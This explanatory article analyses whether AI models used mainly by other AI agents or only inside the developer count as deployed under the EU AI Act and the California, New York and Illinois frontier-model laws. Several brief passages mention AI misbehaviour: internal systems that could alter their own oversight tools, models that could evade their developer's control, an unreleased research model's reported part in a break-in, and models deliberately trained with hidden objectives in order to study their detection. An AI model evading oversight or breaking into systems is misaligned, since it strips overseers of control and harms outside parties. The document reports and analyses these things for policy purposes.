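# When an AI model counts as deployed if its main users are other AI agents

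## What deployment means in law and how AI agents became users of models

In AI law and policy, deployment is the step at which a company starts using an AI model or lets others use it. Deployment triggers many legal duties, such as publishing safety information and assessing the risk of a catastrophe, as well as many promises in AI companies' own safety policies. Legislators mostly wrote the legal triggers for companies that finish building a model and then sell it to people. Since 2025, however, other software has become a heavy user of AI models, partly inside the companies that build them.

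Whether the old triggers still work depends on who calls the model and why. One and the same model can be in any of four situations:

- (a) Customers pay for access, and their software agents call the model through an interface.
- (b) The developer's own agents use the model to run research, including research on the next model.
- (c) The model is a subagent inside a product. Another model hands it tasks and collects the results, and the customer never addresses it.
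- (d) The model only produces training data, and the developer releases a different model that learned from the data.

A person may ultimately be involved in each arrangement, but no person types the requests that the model answers.

### Models, systems and agents

A model is the trained network, a very large set of numbers that turns an input into an output. A system is the model combined with tools, an interface and permissions. One model can be used in several systems. For example, the chatbot that a company sells and the assistant that edits the company's own code may use the same model but have completely different tools and permissions.

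An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps. The model proposes an action, such as running a program or opening a file, then the software around it carries out the action and returns the result, and the cycle repeats. One human instruction can set off hundreds of calls to models this way. Some may go to a subagent, a model or agent that takes tasks from another agent and returns the results. An automated research pipeline is a chain of agents that designs, runs and evaluates experiments, often to build the next model. Distillation, the technique behind situation (d), means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) so that the student gains some of the teacher's abilities.

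The best public measure of how fast agents' share of model use grew comes from OpenRouter, a company that passes requests from millions of users to more than 400 models. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, counted a response as agentic if it ended with the model calling an outside tool. Agentic responses made up 0.3 percent of OpenRouter's tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in January 2025 and 8.5 percent that June. The share began to climb after Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a coding agent, at the end of September 2025. It passed half in March 2026 and reached 76.8 percent in September 2026. Total traffic also grew, so the volume of agentic tokens rose about 450-fold in the last fifteen months of that period.

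These numbers need care because OpenRouter handles only about 2 percent of the world's tokens, and a tool call does not prove that nobody was watching. A coding agent leaves the same record when a programmer is sitting beside it. Counting tokens also makes agents' share of usage look larger, because they read and write a lot. In a sample from the summer and fall of 2026, an agent request took about 48,000 tokens on average and a coding request 61,000, against 9,500 for everything else. By those averages, agent and coding work made up two thirds of the tokens but only about a quarter of the requests. Within agent teams, the work can be even further removed from the customer. *ClawArena-Team* (2026), a benchmark in which a main agent directs a pool of subagents, roughly estimates that the subagents accounted for most of the token volume. OpenRouter's data also covers only traffic that somebody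 bought, so it does not show how much the developers' own agents use models in-house.

### Why product law starts at the market

European product law, the tradition behind the EU's AI Act, ties most duties to "placing on the market". The term means the first time a business supplies a product to the Union market, either for distribution or for use, even if nobody pays. The UK government's *Definition of ‘placing on the market’*, a notice that prepared businesses for Brexit, explained that this requires an offer or agreement, made after the product is manufactured, to transfer ownership, possession or some other right in it. A lease is enough, and the product does not have to be physically delivered.

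One reason for starting there is control. A manufacturer can fix or scrap a product before the sale, but mostly can't afterwards. Control was central to a dispute over a vaccine, because the maker had passed the product to a subsidiary. Under the law of the time, according to a press release from the EU's Court of Justice, an injured person's rights expired ten years after the producer put the product into circulation. Pink Sheet, a pharmaceutical trade publication, reported that the advocate general (an official who advises the court) argued that a product enters circulation when the producer voluntarily gives up control to an unrelated third party. On this view, a transfer inside the group should not count, because a company could then start the ten-year period while keeping the product in a warehouse.

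Market entry also exposes people to a product they had no part in making and usually cannot inspect. It happens on a date that an inspector can check. The UK government says a contract of sale, an invoice or a shipping document will prove this date, and the European Commission explains that the date determines which requirements the product must meet.

None of this requires a human to make the calls. In situation (a), the customer holds the contract and the agents are, in law, the customer's equipment. The developer has therefore supplied the model to an outside party, and the bill will show the date. The law is harder to apply when the developer owns the software that makes the calls, because a company does not make an offer to itself and its agents cannot accept one.

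A developer can retrain or switch off a model it uses internally at any time, which is an argument for leaving the developer alone, but this control only helps if somebody notices a fault. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study from the safety organization Apollo Research, that internal systems might have permission to read, change and run things on their own hardware, training process or oversight tools. They had no public evidence on what permissions companies actually grant, and noted that no outside body checks.

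Internal deployment also reduces outsiders' exposure to a model, but the model can still affect them indirectly. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes internal deployment as upstream of external deployment, because a model that writes code and runs experiments helps determine what the public gets later and how soon. An agent with internet access could also affect outsiders without any release.

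A provable date is the hardest feature of deployment to preserve. A developer's logs might show the first call to a model to the second, but the developer keeps those logs itself, and the first call is probably a test. Kwon and Casper argue that a model can pass from experiment to daily reliance with no identifiable moment of deployment, while engineers keep fine-tuning it and connecting it to new tools. Outsiders also lack the signals that follow a release, such as user reports and press coverage. Some of the danger to the public remains, but there is no longer a release to mark when it begins.

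The Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules, treats a product that someone makes for their own use as not placed on the market, unless the specific law covers own use. EDANA's *The Implementation of the General Product Safety Regulation* (2026), a guide for makers of nonwoven fabrics, reproduces the wording, and the law firm Cooley (2022) noted that the 2022 edition of the Blue Guide had kept the rule. Courts have sometimes been stricter with makers. In 1990 a Danish hospital flushed a donor kidney with a defective fluid to prepare it for transplant into the donor's brother, Mr Veedfald (judgment on BAILII). The public body that ran the hospital had made the fluid and argued that it had never put it into circulation. In 2001 the Court of Justice read the exemptions narrowly and rejected the argument. The parallel with AI research is loose, because the hospital used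 the fluid to treat someone from outside the organisation.

The EU's new liability law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), goes further. It treats software as a product and counts a person who develops a product for their own use as a "manufacturer". It defines "putting into service" as the first commercial use in the Union of a product that has not yet been placed on the market. A developer that ran an unreleased model in Europe for commercial research would therefore seem to have put it into service. The rules cover only products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Under the recitals, in the text from the Council of the EU, an AI system that changes substantially through continuous learning counts as newly supplied or put into service when the change happens. The directive provides compensation for injured people, but it doesn't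 require anyone to test a model in advance or tell a regulator that it exists. A model that runs only on American servers may also never have had a first use in the Union.

### What legislators mean by "deploy"

AI rules draw on five families of trigger:

- A training trigger starts a duty when a developer trains a model, usually above some amount of computation.
- An internal-use trigger starts it when the developer itself puts the model to work.
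- A trigger of supply to a third party requires that somebody outside the company get access, which is what "deploy" means in the state laws on frontier models (general-purpose models above a training threshold of 10^26 computing operations).
- Placing on the market, the EU's term, adds a commercial activity and a territory.
- A capability trigger depends on what the model can do, wherever it is, for instance when tests find that it could help someone build a weapon.

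One law can use several of these for different duties.

Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed texts from the United States and the EU to see whether "deploy" could include internal use. They concluded that in most of them the term could cover more than public or commercial release. Three US Senate bills and one Vermont bill explicitly defined a deployer as anyone who operated an AI system for internal use (in one bill, "for the entity itself") or for others. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 defined deploying as using a high-risk system, without specifying where. A Texas bill used the phrase "put into effect or commercialize", and Stix and colleagues took the "or" as a sign that commercial release is only one kind of deployment. They read the EU AI Act similarly. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops and supplies a system, the deployer is whoever uses it,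 and systems that a provider supplies for its own use are covered.

These texts provide weaker support than their number suggests. All four with the explicit wording were bills, and the three federal ones lapsed when the 2023–2024 Congress ended. Several of the state texts concern decisions about people, so their duties are hard to apply to a research pipeline. Stix and colleagues give the example of an AI developer whose internal system assigns tasks to its research engineers. A Washington State bill's ban on algorithmic discrimination could apply to that developer, but if the system assigned the same tasks to AI agents, the ban would protect no one. Stix and colleagues describe their readings as possible ones and say they are not advocating a creative interpretation of existing law.

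Legislators who addressed frontier models later that year mostly defined deployment more narrowly. Kwon and Casper found that California and New York define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party and cover internal use in separate provisions. A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, limited the term to release or access outside the developer's custody.

The review has held up better on who the users are. Stix and colleagues write that access to an internal model might go to the whole company, chosen teams, a few leaders, or AI systems, and that AI systems could be the only users. In April 2025 they still thought that most users were people or narrow AI systems. If "deploy" means "use", it is sensible to say that a company uses a model when its agents do, since it owns both and gets the benefit. But a duty to inform or warn users serves little purpose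 when every user is a program.

### Two definitions of internal deployment

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) uses "internal deployment" as an umbrella term for a provider making a model or system available within its own organization. Researchers disagree about whether the model must be available only there. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organization that developed it. OpenAI's GPT-4 fitted this description for the six months before its release in 2023. Kwon and Casper use nearly the same definition.

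In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) define an internally deployed model as one that performs privileged tasks inside the laboratory, even if the company also sells it. Privileged tasks materially shape the developer's research or infrastructure, and include AI research, generating training data, evaluating models and maintaining core systems. They would call a model that only its developer can use an "unreleased model", and they accept that such models carry a risk of their own, because outsiders have little chance of judging the models' capabilities.

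The choice of definition affects whether a law on internal deployment would cover Codex, a coding agent that OpenAI sells to customers. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure that its research team also used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. If a law required developers to report on their internal deployments, the exclusive-use definition would let OpenAI leave out a version of Codex already on sale, including everything it did in training its successor, while the privileged-task definition would require the company to include it. The documents that accompany a commercial release would not necessarily supply the missing information, since they mainly describe the product that customers get, and the same model may work in the laboratory with wider permissions and fewer safeguards.

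The broader definition is harder to apply. Anyone can check whether a model is on sale, but the developer is the first to judge whether a task "materially" shapes its research. At a company where AI writes much of the code, nearly every model could meet that test. Still, the broader definition seems to fit research agents better, because the risk comes from what a model can change inside the company, whether or not the model is for sale.

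Both definitions treat use by customers' agents in (a) as external. They disagree about the research agents in (b) once the model is also on sale, and about the teacher in (d) for the same reason, since generating training data is on Charnock and colleagues' list of privileged tasks. The subagent in (c) fits neither definition well. It serves customers, so its use is not exclusive to the developer, and serving customers is not a privileged task, even when no customer can reach the model directly or knows it is there.

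## The EU AI Act and models that never reach a human customer

No article of the EU AI Act mentions internal deployment by name. Whether the Act covers a model that only the developer's own agents use depends on a few definitions, and large penalties depend on the answer. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

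The most detailed analysis is by Matteo Pistillo, who also worked on the Apollo Research study led by Stix. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* introduced the first version in December 2025. The current version, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, dates from May 2026. Pistillo wrote it for a new legal commentary that is meant to present the strongest arguments on each side, according to LawAI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*.

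### What the text covers

Article 2(1) sets the scope of the Act. Three of its points matter here:

- Point (a) covers providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service in the Union. It also covers providers that place general-purpose AI models on the market there. The provider can be based anywhere.
- Point (b) covers deployers of AI systems that are established or located in the Union.
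- Point (c) covers providers and deployers of AI systems in other countries when somebody uses the system's output in the Union.

Article 3 defines placing on the market as the first commercial supply of a system or general-purpose model for distribution or use (points 9 and 10), which is the term's usual meaning in product law. Putting into service (point 11) applies only to systems and means supplying one for first use to a deployer, or for the provider's own use in the Union, for its intended purpose. The definition of a general-purpose model (point 63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market.

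An AI system can come under the Act by being placed on the market or put into service, but a general-purpose model can come under it only by being placed on the market. If a developer builds a coding assistant for its own engineers in Paris, it has put a system into service. On a plain reading, the model inside the assistant stays outside the Act until somebody places that model on the market.

The Act's main safety duties for the most capable models apply to the model itself. Providers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of answers from spring 2025, explains that the rules for systems depend on the context of use, while the rules for models apply however the model is eventually used.

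Recital 97 may close the gap. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that come before the articles of an EU law and explain its aims.) Under this recital, a model should be treated as placed on the market if its provider builds it into the provider's own system and then makes that system available on the market or puts it into service. The recital exempts some internal processes.

None of this changed when EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed other parts of Articles 2 and 3, on matters such as safety components and small companies. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the changes marked, shows point (a) with its old wording.

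One amendment touches on internal use. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, is now solely responsible for supervising most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model. That responsibility covers a deployer only if it is the provider or belongs to the same group. Lawmakers evidently had in mind companies that use systems they built themselves. But the amendment only determines who supervises such a system, so it doesn't by itself bring a model under the Act.

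### The case for coverage

Pistillo's main argument has four steps:

1. The models that frontier companies use internally are mostly general-purpose models.
2. A model can do little research on its own. It needs tools, computing power, permissions and access to the company's code, and a model joined to such things is an AI system.
3. When the provider first makes that system available for its own use in the Union, it puts the system into service.
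4. Under Recital 97, the model inside then counts as placed on the market, and the duties for models apply.

The second and third steps rest partly on the Act's definitions. The Act does not define "supply", but Pistillo infers from other EU product laws that it means making something available. The Act also covers supply free of charge. A system's intended purpose is whatever use its provider intends, so internal research can qualify. The definition of an AI system does not limit who may give it inputs or use its outputs.

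The Act's definition of a deployer largely answers the question of non-human users. A deployer is a person, company or public body that uses an AI system under its authority. When a developer's research agent calls a model, the deployer is therefore the developer, not the agent. The Act does not require a human to type the request.

If the argument holds, few working models fall outside the Act. A model would stay outside it only until someone built the model into a system that was in service, and developers usually do this before public release.

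Pistillo also argues from consequences. Internal systems fall under the Act whatever kind of model they contain. If internal general-purpose models, and the systems built on them, were exempt, the Act would cover an in-house tool built on a narrow model but not the company's most powerful systems, which are often ahead of anything on sale. Pistillo cites an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that in early 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. Pistillo also notes that other commentators regard the duties for models as a "light" version of those for systems. This weakens the argument, because it would make a lighter rule for internal models less strange.

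A more direct argument treats internal use itself as placing on the market. The Blue Guide describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and the EU's deforestation regulation includes use in the trader's own business. If the same ideas applied to the AI Act, a developer that gave a model to its European staff would have supplied it for use on the Union market. Pistillo finds this argument less persuasive than the one based on Recital 97, because treating internal use this way would erase most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

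Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also concluded that the Act may cover unreleased models, and that developers cannot assume it doesn't. Andrš was writing in September 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI research model took part in a break-in at another company. Andrš considers the question especially important for AI systems that create new versions of themselves, because developers often use such systems only internally.

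### The case against coverage

The strongest objection is that a company using its own model has not offered it to anyone, so the model has not been placed on a "market" in the ordinary sense of the word. The Blue Guide's rule on products made for own use supports this objection, unless the specific law says otherwise. The AI Act covers own use only in the definition that applies to systems. Lawmakers used both "placing on the market" and "putting into service" for systems but only "placing on the market" for models, in the same sentence of Article 2(1)(a), and a court could easily conclude that they intended the difference. Pistillo speculates that they saw no need to mention putting models into service because a model in use is nearly always part of a system.

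The exclusion in Article 3(63) is a second obstacle. It covers models used for research before they are placed on the market, which literally describes a model that runs experiments all day. Recital 97 states the exclusion more narrowly, covering only models used for the *sole* purpose of research, development and prototyping, but the article doesn't contain the word "sole".

Supporters of coverage can reply that the exclusion ends when a model is placed on the market, which under Recital 97 happens once the system is in service. Opponents say this has not happened, so the exclusion still applies. Each side has to assume its own answer to when a model is placed on the market, and Article 3(63) cannot settle that question.

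The weight of recitals is also uncertain. As Pistillo notes, the EU's Court of Justice has held that a recital can help interpret a rule but cannot override the law's provisions. Pistillo uses this principle against Recital 109, which seems to exempt anyone who uses a model for scientific research, whatever its developer built it for. A developer could use the same principle against Recital 97, arguing that the recital adds a second trigger for models where the article contains only one.

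Recital 97 is best read as explaining what "placing on the market" includes, not as contradicting the definition, which covers supply for "use" as well as for distribution. The Commission, which enforces the rules for models, repeats the recital in its answers to explain when a model counts as placed on the market. Developers are therefore safer planning around the recital, although the Commission's answers do not bind the courts. A developer that challenged the recital would also risk losing the exemption for internal processes, which appears only there.

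### When internal processes are exempt

As the European Commission summarizes Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system does not place the model on the market if three conditions are all met:

- The provider uses the model only for internal work, and this work is "not essential for providing a product or a service to third parties".
- The use does not affect the rights of natural persons.
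- The model is not a general-purpose model with systemic risk.

The Act presumes that a model belongs to the systemic-risk class if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. The Commission can also designate models with an equivalent impact. The third condition therefore excludes the kind of model that a leading laboratory would use to automate its research. But that condition alone doesn't mean that a model has been placed on the market. The provider must also have built the model into a system and put that system into service in the Union.

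The Commission released guidelines on general-purpose models on 18 July 2025, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include offering it through software libraries, cloud services or mobile apps, and using it for internal processes. The last example supports the view that the Act covers models used only internally, but it has to be read with Recital 97, because the recital's exemption would be empty if every internal use placed a model on the market. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) called the clarifications on this point useful but insufficient and said that companies would still need to assess each case.

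Models below the systemic-risk class can do a lot in a research pipeline, such as grading answers or cleaning training data. For these models, much depends on whether building the next commercial model counts as "essential for providing a product".

On a narrow reading, the product is the one customers have now. A developer's research agents are not essential to it, because the developer could switch them off without immediately affecting the service. A model that screens customers' requests for abuse may be essential, because the developer might have to suspend the service without it. On a broad reading, a company whose business depends on releasing new models provides its products partly by developing them, so any process that the next model could not exist without is essential.

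AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models, shows how hard the line is to draw. In a passage Pistillo quotes, the company reported that AlphaEvolve had made data centers, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of the models it runs on. Those gains are valuable, but Google could presumably have trained the models without AlphaEvolve at a higher cost. That would be much harder to say of a pipeline of agents that wrote most of the training code, produced the data and chose the experiments.

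The most workable test is probably whether the developer could still deliver the next model on roughly the same terms without the agents. Occasional help would then be exempt and a fully automated pipeline would not. But a company would come to depend on the agents gradually, so its duties would have no clear start date. The research also comes before the product, which the company may abandon, so an inspector who looked at the pipeline halfway through might not be able to tell whether it was essential to anything.

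The second condition could also cover some research systems. An agent that only edits training code will rarely affect anyone's rights, but one that also rates the company's researchers might.

### The two research exemptions

Two paragraphs of Article 2 exclude certain research, even if the model or system is otherwise covered. The exclusion in Article 2(6) depends on the purpose of the model or system, while the one in Article 2(8) applies to the period before it is in use.

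#### Scientific research

Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models, along with their output, from the Act if the developer made them specifically for scientific research and development and put them into service for that purpose alone. Under Recital 25, any other system that a company uses for research stays under the Act. A general-purpose model that the company also sells, or uses in its legal department, does not qualify for the exclusion. A model trained only to do AI research is harder to classify, because the Act does not define scientific research.

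Recital 25 excludes "product-oriented" research from the Act only until the resulting system or model is placed on the market or put into service. Pistillo looked for the boundary between scientific and product-oriented research in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which draws a similar line. Under REACH, scientific research uses less than one tonne of a substance a year and takes place under controlled conditions, which the EU's chemicals agency describes as measures that limit people's and the environment's exposure to the substance. Product and process research develops a product or further develops a substance, and it can take place in a pilot plant or in full-scale production.

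Pistillo takes two tests from this comparison, scale and purpose. Researchers sometimes deliberately train a small model to have a fault, such as a hidden objective, to see whether they can detect it. They also study how models compute their answers. OpenAI, for example, trained models with an architecture similar to GPT-2, an old and small model, and forced most of their weights to zero to make their computations easier to trace. Pistillo counts such work as scientific. Making better use of processors, or finding training methods that fix weaknesses in current systems, would be product-oriented. By these tests, most of what an automated research pipeline does at a commercial laboratory falls outside the exemption.

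The comparison has limits, and Pistillo discusses several of them. Scientific research can be very large in scale. About 3,000 people signed the paper from one of the experiments that found the Higgs boson. Unlike REACH, the recitals of the EU's data protection law favour a broad reading of scientific research that includes technological development and privately funded work. Purpose is also hard to fix in advance, since a new learning method may start as basic research and become the basis of a product the next year. Finally, AI research has no obvious equivalent of a tonne.

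Article 2(6) applies to "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo reads the "or" as possibly exempting a system built only for scientific research even if it contains a general-purpose model. Another chapter of the same commentary takes a different view. If Pistillo is right, a developer could argue that its exempt system never brings the model into the Act through Recital 97, but the developer would still have to show that the system's research was scientific.

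#### Research before first use

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development regarding an AI system or model from the Act until that system or model is placed on the market or put into service. When a model writes the code for its successor in an automated pipeline, the successor is the one being developed, so work on it can be exempt. The model writing the code is already in use, and the exemption no longer covers it if that use counts as putting a system into service.

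The line between testing and use is less clear. Pistillo quotes Anthropic as saying that it deployed several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 for "provisional internal use and evaluation" late in training. An engineer who tries an unfinished version of a model on real work is both testing and using it. Development normally runs from planning and small experiments through pre-training, the large first training run, to post-training, which refines the result. Pistillo thinks Article 2(8) could cover all of these activities or only some.

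New guidance may help a little. Interoperable Europe, an EU portal on digital public services, reported that the Commission planned guidelines for 2026 on practical questions. Companies and others had asked for more detail on the research exemptions, particularly for pre-clinical research and medical products. Answers for those fields might not settle what counts as scientific research at an AI company.

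### Duties that begin before release

Once the Act covers a model with systemic risk, many of its duties also cover the period before the model was finished. The European Commission says certain duties apply during the development of models intended for the market, despite Article 2(8), and it expects to start talking to their providers early in that phase.

A provider's first duty is to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will. Under the guidelines, the Commission expects providers to estimate the total computation before the large pre-training run starts, so a notification may be due before the model exists. The notification must include the estimate, to two significant figures, and the method used to calculate it. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking the total throughout the model's life.

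The provider must also continuously assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with the large pre-training run and to include all later development, release and use. Documentation must cover training and testing, and cybersecurity must cover the physical infrastructure as well as the model.

A provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for taking a model out of the systemic-risk class. This probably rules out the argument that a powerful model is safe because it never leaves the company, since keeping a model in-house is a safeguard and doesn't change what the model can do.

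The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can use to show how they comply, is more specific about internal use. Measure 7.1 of its Safety and Security chapter, which Pistillo quotes, requires signatories to describe in a Model Report how they have used the model and expect to use it, including "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". They must also list the versions on the market or in use and explain how those versions differ in their risks and safeguards. The Code's glossary defines use as use by the signatory or by others, so a signatory with a covered model cannot leave its research agents out of the report just because customers never see them.

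Other measures in the Code apply more broadly. Under Measure 7.3, the signatory gives a high-level account of how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including any development done with the help of other AI models. Measures 1.2 and 4.2 require the signatory to assess risks throughout the model's life and to continue development or use only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

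The July 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to give the Code general validity through a formal act. The European Parliament and Council explained that such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption that a provider complies with the law, although providers can still rely on a code the Commission has assessed as adequate.

All these duties apply only to providers, and the Act defines a provider of a general-purpose model as someone who develops it *and* places it on the market. If first internal use in the Union counts as placing on the market, a company that plans such use should notify the Commission before it trains the model. If only release counts, a company with no plans to release the model may never have to notify anyone.

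### A research model in an American data centre

Suppose an American company trains a model using more than 10^25 operations and never sells access to it. The model's only users are research agents in a US data centre, which use it to write training code, plan experiments and judge the results. The agents send reports to the company's staff in an EU office, who use them to develop the next commercial model but cannot query the research model themselves.

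The model and its tools clearly form an AI system. It is less clear that the company has put the system into service for its own use *in the Union*, and Pistillo acknowledges that nobody knows how the authorities will interpret those words. It stretches the text to say that the company uses the system in Europe through its agents because its European staff depend on the results. The Act has a separate rule for output used in the Union, and that rule would add much less if using the output already counted as using the system. Article 2(1)(b) raises the same problem, because the European staff would count as deployers if they operated the system, but they only read its output.

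Article 2(1)(c) fits much better. Pistillo gives almost the same example, in which a foreign provider runs a research system abroad and shares the output with its European staff. Output includes content, recommendations and decisions, so research reports qualify. The scientific exemption does not apply, since the company's research is aimed at a product. Article 2(8) does not apply either, because the company already relies on the system in its daily work. The Act therefore probably covers the system.

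Although the Act covers the system, it may not cover the model. Article 2(1)(c) applies only to systems, while the duties to notify, assess systemic risk and report serious incidents fall on providers that place a model on the Union market. Under Recital 97, putting a system into service can count as placing its model on the market, but this system came under the Act because its output was used in the Union, and it was arguably never put into service there. Systemic-risk models cannot use the exemption for internal processes, but on this reading the company doesn't need it because it never placed the model on the Union market.

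To apply the Act to the model, a regulator would have to argue that European staff who rely on the reports are using the system in the Union, or that Recital 97 also applies to systems put into service outside the Union. Both arguments are possible, but considerably weaker than the argument for covering an internal system that people in Europe can use directly.

If they fail, the remaining duties are light. The company must help its staff learn to work with AI, a duty that lawmakers softened in July 2026, and must not use the system for practices the Act bans. A system that writes and tests code would not obviously be high-risk, and the main rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The Commission would receive no notification of the model and no assessment of its systemic risks. Even if the company had signed the Code, it would not have to submit a Model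 Report for the model.

Small changes in the facts would produce a different result. If the company gave its European staff a login, it would be much easier to say that it had put the system into service for its own use in the Union, even with its servers in America. Under Recital 97, the Act would then cover the model too, and the full set of duties would apply.

The same would happen if the company sold a version of the model in Europe. In the guidelines, the European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. A stronger version kept for research would therefore share the legal status of the version on sale, and under Measure 7.1 a signatory would have to describe both. A research model from a separate pre-training run would not be covered this way.

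If the company released only the next model, the Act would cover that model but still not the research model. The Commission might learn something about the research model from the company's account, required by Measure 7.3, of how it planned to develop the released model further, but that account is high-level and covers only the next six months.

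## California, New York and Illinois: deployment as supply to a third party

An American developer that keeps its research model out of Europe still has to comply with state law. Three states have passed very similar laws on frontier models. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York enacted the RAISE Act that December and amended it in March 2026 to resemble California's law. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

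These laws are clearer than the EU AI Act about models used only inside a company, because they have separate rules for deployment and internal use. A large developer that deploys a model has to publish a report about it. If only its own staff and agents use the model, the developer sends a confidential summary of the risks to a state office, and the public may never learn that the model exists.

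### The definition of "deploy"

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, unless the access is "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model" (text reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack). The New York State Assembly's (2026) bill to amend the RAISE Act has the same definition and exception. (The amended act has the Senate number S.8828, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).) The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same definition but a slightly wider exception, for "researching, developing, or evaluating" the model.

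Deploying does not require commercial activity, unlike "placing on the market" in EU law, so a free preview for one outside company is enough. The definition doesn't mention human users, and a company that connects a model to its agents is combining the model with other software.

Stix and colleagues found that "deploy" could include internal use in many other American texts, but that reading is hard to defend for these three laws. All three define catastrophic risk as a risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so use and deployment are evidently different things. The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control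 of its developer or user.

A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a frontier model, so the laws cover it even if it never deploys anything. But the main duties on internal use apply only to *large* frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A company that trains models only to build better models may have nothing to sell. If investors funded it entirely, it could stay below the threshold for years without having to send the state a summary of its internal use. It would still have to report serious incidents, and it could not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

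### What the public learns and what only the state learns

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. It can include the report in a system card, the safety document that laboratories usually release with a model. Under the California provisions on Counsel Stack (2025), the public learns:

- the model's release date, languages and types of output
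- its intended uses and any general restrictions on them
- how a person can contact the developer
- if the developer is large, a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its safety framework.

Internal use does not trigger this report. Large developers must address internal use in two other documents, only one of which is public.

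The frontier AI framework is public and describes how the company manages catastrophic risk. It must explain how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". It must also cover how the company protects unreleased models from theft and addresses the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. New York requires the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" these matters, while California and Illinois only require it to describe how it "approaches" them. The framework gives the company's general method, but doesn't necessarily show which models the company uses internally, what permissions they have or what the latest assessment found.

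That information could appear in the confidential internal-use summary. A large developer must send the state "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California, the developer chooses the schedule and notifies the Office of Emergency Services. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services must agree to the schedule. The Illinois wording probably requires the state's agreement too.

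The word "any" means that this clause does not itself require the developer to assess anything. That requirement comes from the framework, which the developer writes and must then follow. If a framework calls for assessing research agents once a year, three of the four quarterly summaries might contain nothing new about them.

All three states exempt the internal-use summaries from their public records laws. New York's office may share them with other government bodies. The equivalent clauses in California and Illinois mention incident reports but not the summaries, so it is less clear that those states' offices can share the summaries.

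California lawmakers chose this secrecy. Two and a half weeks before the governor signed SB 53, an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed recent amendments that had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. One amendment replaced the required public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models with confidential summaries. Others dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and limited some categories of reportable incident to cases of actual harm.

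The committee noted that transparency reports cover only released models, and it called the summaries particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment.

A description of what an unreleased model can do might help competitors or attackers, and Kwon and Casper accept that developers have legitimate trade secrets in their models and evaluation methods. For released models, which also involve trade secrets, the laws allow the developer to black out sensitive passages if it describes what it removed and why. Lawmakers could have done the same for internal use, and the public would then at least have known that an assessment existed.

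### Cases near the line

None of the three laws defines "third party", so the answers below are readings of the text, not settled law.

#### Affiliates and contractors

A developer's sister company might run the developer's research agents. If the sister company is a third party, giving it the model is deployment, and the developer must publish a transparency report. The sister company may count as a third party because it is a separate legal entity and lawmakers defined "affiliate" but did not exclude affiliates from the definition of "deploy".

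On the other hand, the laws combine the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, which treats the group as a single business for that purpose. In New York and Illinois, a "person" can also be a group of persons acting in concert. A developer would probably prefer to read "third party" as excluding its affiliates, because that keeps the agents' work confidential. This reading also fits the ordinary meaning of the term somewhat better, since a company under common control is not really an outsider.

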